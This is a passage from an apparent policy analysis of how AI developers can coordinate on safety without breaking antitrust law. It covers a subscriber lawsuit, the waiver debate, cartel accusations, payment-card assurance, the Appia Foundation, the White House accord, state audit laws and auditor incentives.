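Commitments, notification and checks make a pause effective, because without them each firm would suspect the others of continuing. They are also the evidence a plaintiff needs to prove an agreement. Slowing alone is legally safest, but in Gan's model one lab that did so achieved only about a quarter of the safety gain from a common rule.

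Safety may not be a valid defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that an industry could not exempt itself by showing that competition was dangerous.

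AI developers have two possible answers, but no court has tested either. Felstead notes that a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the product, so a judge might be more lenient than in a dispute between engineers and their clients. Judges have also accepted agreements that a product needs in order to exist, such as sports teams agreeing on the rules of a game. That comparison works better for shared standards than for pauses, since developers already sell AI models without an agreement to pause.

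### The waiver, the lawsuit and the experts

Amodei wrote in an essay of 12 September 2026 that some useful forms of coordination would be legally challenging. He suggested that the government could mediate talks or agree to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Sam Altman replied on X that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. He cited airlines as another industry whose members help each other with safety (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*).

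The two companies disagree less than this suggests. Amodei wanted the waiver for only some conversations, and the hardest items on his list are limits on the pace of development. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that OpenAI's talks appeared to concern safety cooperation, not a broad agreement to slow down. Under the ranking above, both companies could be right. Others in the industry seem to have asked for more. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

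On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they claim on behalf of all paying subscribers that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this makes subscriptions worth less. They want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and that in it the plaintiffs call the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

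The complaint argues that Amodei's request for a waiver showed that the companies understood their plan as coordination, and that their going ahead without one showed intent. It does not accuse them of inventing the danger. If a court treats the arrangement as illegal per se, their motives will not be a defense.

The plaintiffs still must prove that an agreement existed. Felstead notes that courts do not find a violation when a few large firms merely follow each other's lead. Executives who praise a proposal on the same day have gone further, but they have not necessarily promised to limit anything. Lehane's remark is better evidence of contact between the firms, though it concerned safety work, which is mostly lawful.

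The risk of even a weak antitrust suit can discourage lawful cooperation. In the earlier example, five firms saved a total of 13 by sharing a tool, or 2.6 each. If defending a suit costs one firm 50, a 5.2% chance of being sued cancels its saving. Large developers could easily afford the lawyers but might still decide that a modest saving is not worth years in court.

Officials from both parties oppose a special exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's Republican chairman, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests and compared them to digging a moat around the companies' business. Mondaq reports that Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, said genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, offered a meeting to any lab with a specific concern. Miller also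 argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities deserves special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another, citing the *Professional Engineers* decision, objected to weighing safety against competition at all, and preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law. At least one was willing to consider an exemption for explicit coordination. The Chamber quotes its experts anonymously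 and does not say how many took part, so its report shows the range of opinion better than how common each view was.

The experts suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a specific plan. A letter would suit a cross-testing contract or a jointly built classifier, whose terms the firms can write down in advance. But Mondaq notes that guidance only describes how an agency will use its discretion. Courts may find it persuasive, but it cannot stop private plaintiffs from suing, so a favorable letter would not have prevented *Buist*.

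Only Congress can offer firmer protection. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data from them. Asianet Newsable reported that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill by mid-September. Such an exemption would protect the exchange of threat information, which already carries the least risk, but not agreements on pace.

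### Do common standards keep newcomers out?

The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American labs of forming a cartel. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant firms writing them while also deciding how fast the technology advances. He gives two historical examples. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three credit-rating firms without publishing criteria for how others could qualify. There were still only three 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In 1985, European carmakers won an exemption from competition law by arguing that cars were complex, safety-critical machines, which gave them control over who could sell and service them.

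Both examples show how a safety or quality rule can protect the companies that already meet it. In the first, the barrier came from the missing criteria. A standard would avoid that problem if it published its requirements and let any evaluator or developer apply to meet them. The European exemption instead let manufacturers choose who could compete in selling and repairing their cars. A standards body that let its founders decide who could join would be closer to that. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* reports that the plan grew out of a proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for a regulator funded mostly by the industry.

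Cohere has an interest in the outcome. It sells models to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries, and would have to meet whatever standard the larger firms agreed. In METR's 2025 comparison, its safety policy was among those without commitments on elicitation. A common standard would probably require elicitation, so Cohere would have to spend money on it, as its largest rivals already do.

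Companies can also use the threshold itself against competitors. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a rival's model passes. Suppose three large developers all check every request with a classifier, and they write a standard that requires one. A rival that achieves the same protection by removing dangerous material from its training data would fail that standard but could pass one based on results. The three developers could write such a standard without bad intentions, since people tend to describe good practice in terms of what they already do.

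Developers of openly downloadable models are the most exposed to rules that prescribe particular safety methods. They cannot monitor requests or check identities once users run the model on their own computers, so a standard that requires either would exclude them. Perhaps some dangerous models should not be openly available, but that decision should rest on a judgement about the danger, not on a checklist written by firms that sell access over the internet. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, says that open models may be the biggest long-term competitive threat to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

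Common controls can also lower the cost of entry. In the earlier example, a newcomer pays 10 to build a tool or 3 to connect a shared one, so a free shared tool saves it 7. Suppose the standard also requires an outside audit costing 8. The newcomer then pays 11, slightly more than the 10 it would have paid to build its own tool without an audit. A newcomer that had planned to have neither a tool nor an audit would pay 11 instead of nothing. That is 22% of revenue for a newcomer with revenue of 50, but about 1% for an established developer with revenue of 1,000.

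Whether the balance favours newcomers therefore depends mostly on the cost of proving compliance. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Few start-ups could pay $200 million a year, so a standard based on evaluation at that scale would shut them out. But a smaller developer has fewer models and less traffic to examine, so its bill should be lower if the rules allow a smaller audit.

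The shared tools also have to be open to newcomers. ROOST's free software and the Inspect framework are available to anyone, and Felstead lists support for smaller labs among the benefits of pooling computing power for safety tests. AI Central describes a more restricted arrangement, Project Glasswing, a consortium that Anthropic set up to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. Only members received access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic said was far more capable than any publicly available one. The consortium may well have made infrastructure safer, and limiting access to a model that finds security flaws is a sensible precaution. But members also got a better tool than their competitors could buy, and AI Central cites an analysis arguing that the arrangement might violate the Sherman Act.

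The accusation that cooperation on controls amounts to a cartel is weakest against tests and tools that anyone can use, and strongest against private agreements on thresholds and pace. Large developers could answer much of it by giving smaller and open-model developers a vote on common requirements, defining those requirements by results, and scaling audit fees to a developer's size. Each step would also make the standard easier to defend under EU law, which favours open participation. None of these steps would protect an agreement to slow down, which only a legislature can safely authorise.

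## Common assurance for private controls

A firm can keep a control private and still let outsiders compare it with its rivals' controls. The firms would have to share the requirements that the controls must meet, the tests that show whether they meet them, and the qualifications of the auditors who run the tests. This avoids most of the objections to sharing the controls themselves. Rivals don't see each other's probes or cut-offs, and a flaw in one firm's classifier does not expose the others. Every firm also remains free to do better than the common requirements, which the carmakers in the AdBlue cartel had agreed not to do. But everyone who uses the results has to trust the auditors, and few people have audited an AI developer.

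### From requirement to reliance

A developer might be required to block requests for help with biological weapons, and might use a classifier to do so. Nobody can test whether the developer meets this requirement until a criterion defines which requests count and how many misses are too many. For example, the criterion might be that the classifier must miss fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests in an agreed collection and must check the traffic of every model the developer runs. The evidence is whatever bears on the criterion, such as test results and system records of when the classifier was on. An auditor compares the evidence with the criterion and reports a finding. A customer, insurer or regulator then relies on the finding instead of examining the classifier again.

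The criterion also has to specify the test size. Suppose an auditor wants 95% confidence that the classifier misses fewer than 5% of dangerous requests. A test of 59 requests is enough if the classifier catches them all, since a classifier with a 5% miss rate would do that only 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). But a good classifier that misses 1% would fail this test 45% of the time. With 1,000 requests, the auditor can allow up to 38 misses at the same confidence level, and a classifier that misses 1% will almost always pass. Two auditors who apply the same 5% limit with different test sizes could therefore reach opposite findings about the same classifier.

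Accountants who write SOC 2 reports on companies' computer controls distinguish between a control that is well designed on a given day and one that worked throughout a period of months. Before the Hugging Face breach, a report on the design of OpenAI's monitoring might have been favourable, even though the company was not running it on the model involved. An auditor who checked the records for every model, including unreleased ones, could have found the gap.

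Even a correct finding can mislead people who don't know what the auditor left out. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake a narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants reports to state who did the work, which safeguards they examined and what they excluded. Desai's company sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who may offer it, but readers need to know an audit's scope whoever carries it out.

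### One standard for five card companies

The payment-card industry has used this arrangement for two decades. In the early 2000s Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB each ran a security programme for the shops and payment processors that handled their customers' card numbers. A shop that accepted all five cards had to follow five sets of rules with much the same purpose. In December 2004 the companies merged their rules into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, and in September 2006 they founded a council to maintain it.

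The standard has twelve main requirements, from network security to staff policies, each with testing procedures. The council trains and approves the outside assessors. A shop that handles more than six million transactions a year on one card network generally needs a full annual assessment, while most smaller shops fill in a questionnaire. The card companies share only the requirements, the tests and the assessors' qualifications. Each company enforces the standard itself, and shops choose and run their own security systems.

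Several firms that had passed an assessment later lost large numbers of card details, or were already losing them:

- Hannaford Brothers, an American supermarket chain, passed in February 2008, a day after learning that intruders had been in its systems for about two months. The thieves took around 4.2 million card numbers.
- Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for shops, passed in April 2008. In January 2009 it disclosed a breach that exposed about 130 million cards.
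- Target, another retailer, passed in September 2013. Two months later, thieves began stealing the details of about 40 million cards.

Visa told critics in 2009 that investigators had never found a breached company to be compliant at the time of its breach. This defends the standard but casts doubt on the assessments. If a company that passed in April was out of compliance when it was breached, either the assessor had missed something or the company had let its controls lapse afterwards. A bank relying on the April report couldn't have known about either problem. These cases show how quickly a finding can go out of date, but they don't show that the standard failed overall, since nobody knows how many breaches it prevented.

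The card companies also had two advantages that AI developers lack. They wrote rules for other firms, whereas AI developers would be writing rules for themselves. They could also enforce their rules, because most shops would lose too much business if they refused cards. A large customer such as a bank has some of that power over an AI developer, and a government has more, but no private body can cut a developer off from its whole market.

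### Appia's two layers

The Appia Foundation, a Linux Foundation project from June 2026, aims to bring common criteria to the whole AI supply chain. Its specifications will have two layers. The "Requirements and Guidance" layer corresponds to the start of the process above, and the "Assessment Enablement" layer is meant to help assessors check whether a system conforms. Together they are meant to supply test criteria, guidelines for evaluators and a classification of AI system components. Appia is building on existing international standards, which are often too general for an assessor to apply directly. The Linux Foundation's list of 13 initial members also includes Arm, Ericsson, Mastercard and Siemens, but not Anthropic or Meta.

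Appia calls its plan for reusing evidence "pass-through": each firm assesses only its own part, and firms further down the chain accept the result.

Suppose a bank buys an assistant for handling complaints. The assistant reads a customer's email, looks up the account and drafts a reply, using a model that the vendor rents from a developer. The bank has to show its regulator that the assistant won't reveal one customer's details to another and can't move money without a member of staff. Today the bank might send the vendor a long questionnaire. The vendor would forward some of the questions to the developer, which might decline to answer, and the next bank would send the vendor a different questionnaire. Under pass-through, each firm would contribute its own part:

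| Firm | Evidence it supplies | When the bank can rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tests of the model and its misuse safeguards, and an assessment of the security of its servers | The vendor rents the version that the auditor tested, with the same safeguards switched on |
| Vendor | Tests showing that the assistant opens only the account of the customer who wrote, and cannot make payments | The bank installs the product in the configuration that the auditor tested |
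| Bank | Tests on its own emails, plus its staff permissions, approval rules and logs | The bank produces this evidence itself |

The conditions in the last column matter as much as the evidence. A developer may sell the same model with different safeguards to different customers, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos, so a finding about one version doesn't apply to the other. If the bank lets the assistant issue refunds, the vendor's evidence about payments no longer applies.

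The potential saving is large. Suppose 50 banks each buy ten AI products from a pool of 20 vendors, each of which sells one product built on a model from one of three developers. If every bank assesses each product it buys and the underlying model, the banks carry out 1,000 assessments. With pass-through, auditors carry out 23 assessments, one for each developer and vendor, and the banks carry out 500 smaller checks of their own installations. If an assessment costs 10 and a check costs 2, the total cost falls from 10,000 to 1,230, about 80% of which is for the banks' own checks. The common controls that banks are writing through FINOS could make those checks cheaper too.

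Reusing an assessment also spreads its mistakes. If an auditor wrongly clears one developer, every bank with a product built on that developer's model inherits the error. Separate assessments would provide some extra protection, though perhaps not much, since all the banks would rely on the same developer's answers to their questionnaires.

Evidence about AI models also goes out of date faster than evidence about card systems. If a developer replaces its model every two months and an auditor tests it once a year on a release day, the evidence applies to the current model for only two months of the year. Quarterly testing would raise that to six. Desai reports that the American accountants' institute (AICPA) and AIUC, a company that certifies and insures AI agents, now offer a SOC 2 examination together with quarterly technical tests of a firm's agents.

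So far Appia has mostly published plans. It launched with a white paper, and the Linux Foundation described the specifications as work to come. OpenAI also wrote, when it joined, that Appia "will develop" them. The bank in the example therefore cannot yet cite Appia criteria in a contract. Insurers may be among the first to want them. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurance firm Armilla AI, said at the launch that AI systems become more insurable when people can assess them against credible, shared criteria.

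### The White House accord

The largest developers have promised audits without agreeing on criteria. Six companies did so in September in the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists four layers that each company is to have: internal controls that monitor its models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats, a team that makes sure the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The agreement is voluntary. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and that it had no enforcement mechanisms.

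The accord gives every company the same structure for assurance but lets each decide the content. It sets no technical standards for what auditors must test and names no auditors, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. Auditors assess whether controls "are operating as intended", and the developer decides what is intended. If one company intends its classifier to catch 90% of dangerous requests and another intends 99%, both can pass even though the first lets through ten times as many.

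On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | What each company has promised | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what they test and when they finish |
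| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | How strict they are, since each company sets its own |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check that the company is keeping to the accord | Whether anyone outside the company sees the review |

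CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House's phrase "minimum internal standards for internal controls". Because the standards are internal, six companies could meet the January deadline with six different minimums, and the differences between their safety frameworks suggest that they will. The dates are also in the wrong order, because companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors would check. An auditor could use that month to criticise a weak draft, but an auditor that helps write the standards should not judge compliance with them.

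The companies could still agree on a common minimum. According to CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*, they promised in the accord to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the agreement a start. Crowell & Moring notes that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

It is also unclear who will see the results. The auditors report to each company's board committee, and none of the promises includes publishing their findings, so a bank may never see a report it could rely on. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, has suggested that government officials should keep the ability to verify compliance and take enforcement action while auditors report to boards. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes him as saying in an interview that the government would not just "sit around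 and wait" for companies to vouch for themselves. The task force has not yet made his suggestion a rule.

### A planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have a more ambitious plan that would supply the common criteria and auditor qualifications the accord lacks. It is based on a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a body, backed by the US government, that would test the most capable models for dangerous abilities. Most of its board would be independent. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, but passing the tests could later be legally required to sell a model in the United States, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

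The developers' plan was modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for FINRA, but it can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. The White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private AI regulator, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. The resulting proposal, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would have no government oversight, and its enforcement powers remain undecided.

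The Authority's planned work covers much of the middle position. It would turn developers' public safety promises into benchmarks, support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting incidents, and certify audit firms and individual auditors. 李 reports that the working group was still debating whether the Authority should run tests itself, since the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this work. The founders did not expect Meta or most developers of open models to be in the first round of evaluations, but those developers could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough.

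The better-sourced reports describe the Authority as a plan, though some accounts treat it as already launched. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, The Straits Times reported. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing people familiar with the matter, put the hoped-for launch at the end of 2026 or early 2027. The name was also tentative. ETV Bharat wrote that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, to be chief executive, while 李 cautioned that the group had not yet contacted some of the candidates. None of the accord's December commitments gives the Authority a role. It is safest to treat the Authority as a proposal until it names its leaders and members or issues a standard.

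A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that a new body would solve much, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create organisations in response to public concern. The Authority would overlap with the Forum, which the same three companies founded with Microsoft, and partly with Appia. It would be sensible for the Authority to write criteria for the most capable models and Appia to write those for products built on them, but nobody has announced such a division.

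### Audits under state law

A developer that ignores the accord would face only criticism, but states have begun to put what it promises into law. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The governor signed it in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

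California has taken the opposite approach, regulating auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September. From January 2029, auditors must register before selling audits of compliance with the state's AI rules. An auditor may not take a job if a financial or business interest would be likely to impair its objectivity. It may not evaluate its own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible at the developer for the subject of the audit. Each report must state its scope, results and supporting documents, and the auditor must keep the records for at least ten years.

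Auditors can also apply for a voluntary second tier of state credentials to become "independent verification organisations". California doesn't require developers to have an audit, but having one can reduce their legal liability when an AI system causes harm. Newsom later moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing these organisations inside the most advanced companies.

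Illinois's audit requirement and California's registration requirement for auditors would work better together, since an audit requirement without rules for auditors gives developers an incentive to hire the most lenient one. Illinois developers will need auditors in 2028, a year before California's requirement is due to begin, though the accelerated timetable could bring it forward. Developers operating in both states could hire a California-registered firm for the Illinois audit, but separate state criteria would bring back some of the duplication that common assurance is meant to remove.

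A federal law could set one rule for the whole country. Anthropic's draft bill would have outside evaluators register with the Commerce Department and regularly review the largest developers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists would have to tell the department within 72 hours, even if a board preferred to keep the finding quiet. The accord does not ensure such disclosure. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, so its effect on assurance would depend on whether its criteria were stricter than the ones it replaced.

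### What auditors need to see

An auditor needs access to confidential information to check a private control. To confirm that a classifier misses fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, the auditor needs to run it with the cut-off the developer uses. To check how often it wrongly blocks ordinary users, the auditor needs a sample of real traffic, some of which the developer may not have the right to share. Under Anthropic's new design for business customers, for example, the records can be stored in the customers' own cloud accounts, so an auditor might need the customers' permission as well.

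*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much an audit can establish. The levels range from time-limited examinations of particular systems to continuous verification of the developer's claims, with methods meant to hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the next one up as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They reject public transparency as a substitute for audits because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

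With a common scale like this, the bank in the earlier example could see that one developer's favourable report came from a week of testing and another's from a year inside the company. The permanent, employee-level access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised would make the higher levels possible. But an auditor with that access at several rivals would know more about their methods than any competitor does, so a leak would undo much of the benefit of keeping the controls private. The auditor would also become a shared component. If one firm audits four developers and its staff don't know about a type of misuse, it will miss the same weakness at all four.

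Expertise is scarce too. Most people who know how to test a frontier model's classifiers have worked for a developer. California's 12-month rule keeps them from auditing work they were recently responsible for, which protects independence but leaves fewer people eligible. Desai argues that a good audit needs both technical evaluators who understand models and assurance professionals who know how to examine controls and evidence. A mixed team would also let a former developer employee explain a system while someone else signs the finding.

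### Who pays the auditor

Under the accord, each developer hires its own auditor and can replace it the next year if it dislikes a finding. Suppose an auditor expects to earn 100 from a developer over five years, and a critical report would create a 50% chance of losing the client. A critical report then costs the auditor 50 on average. Softening the report might carry a 5% chance that an accident exposes the problem and costs the auditor 400 in damages and lost business, for an expected loss of 20. The auditor does better by being lenient, even though it has a reputation to protect.

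*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showing that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people re-measure some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

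AI developers could copy this design by paying into a fund that assigns the auditors. The Standards Authority could run the fund, but the Authority's founders would also be the fund's largest clients, so a state registry might be a better choice. Repeating an auditor's measurements would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second inspector can put a probe in the same chimney. Two AI auditors may disagree because they chose different tests.

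The UK's AI Security Institute doesn't consider the methods ready to become rules. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes rapid progress that has outpaced several risk management practices, especially for dangers that emerge while a company is still developing a model. The institute wants to help establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", and does not seek to impose requirements.

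Auditors can do useful work in the meantime, because some criteria can be checked without new science. They can check whether the monitoring was on for every model, whether staff reviewed what it flagged, and whether the version on sale is the one the developer tested. They can also check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, but they can't yet say with much authority whether the framework's requirements are sufficient. For tests of what a model can do, common disclosure rules can come before common pass marks. OpenAI recommends that outside evaluators state which system they tested, what tools it had, how they brought out its abilities, what resources they used and how they checked the results.

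### The missing component safety case

Developers mostly don't supply evidence their customers can use, although the bank example assumed that the developer would. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. A component safety case makes this argument for one part of a system and lists the conditions under which it holds, so that anyone building the part into a larger system can check them.

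Carmakers' suppliers already work this way. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, a chip maker can develop a chip without knowing which car will use it. The chip maker states its assumptions about how the car will use the chip, and the carmaker has to confirm that they hold. AI developers instead publish safety reports on whole models, such as Google's 217-page report on Gemini 4 Argon, which mainly support the developer's decision to release the model. A vendor building the complaints assistant needs other information, such as how often the model mixes up two customers' records when it can search a database, and how that rate changes with the next version.

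Developers have reasons not to give customers detailed safety arguments. They can't foresee every product that customers will build, a written claim about safety may come up in court, and a detailed argument may reveal how a private safeguard works. Listing the conditions under which their findings hold would avoid much of this. A developer could state that its findings apply to one named version, with the misuse classifier on and certain kinds of tools connected, and promise to tell customers when any of these changes. A vendor could check each condition without seeing the classifier. Appia's classification of components would be a natural place to define the list, and a vendor that rents models from three developers could then ask all three for the same list.
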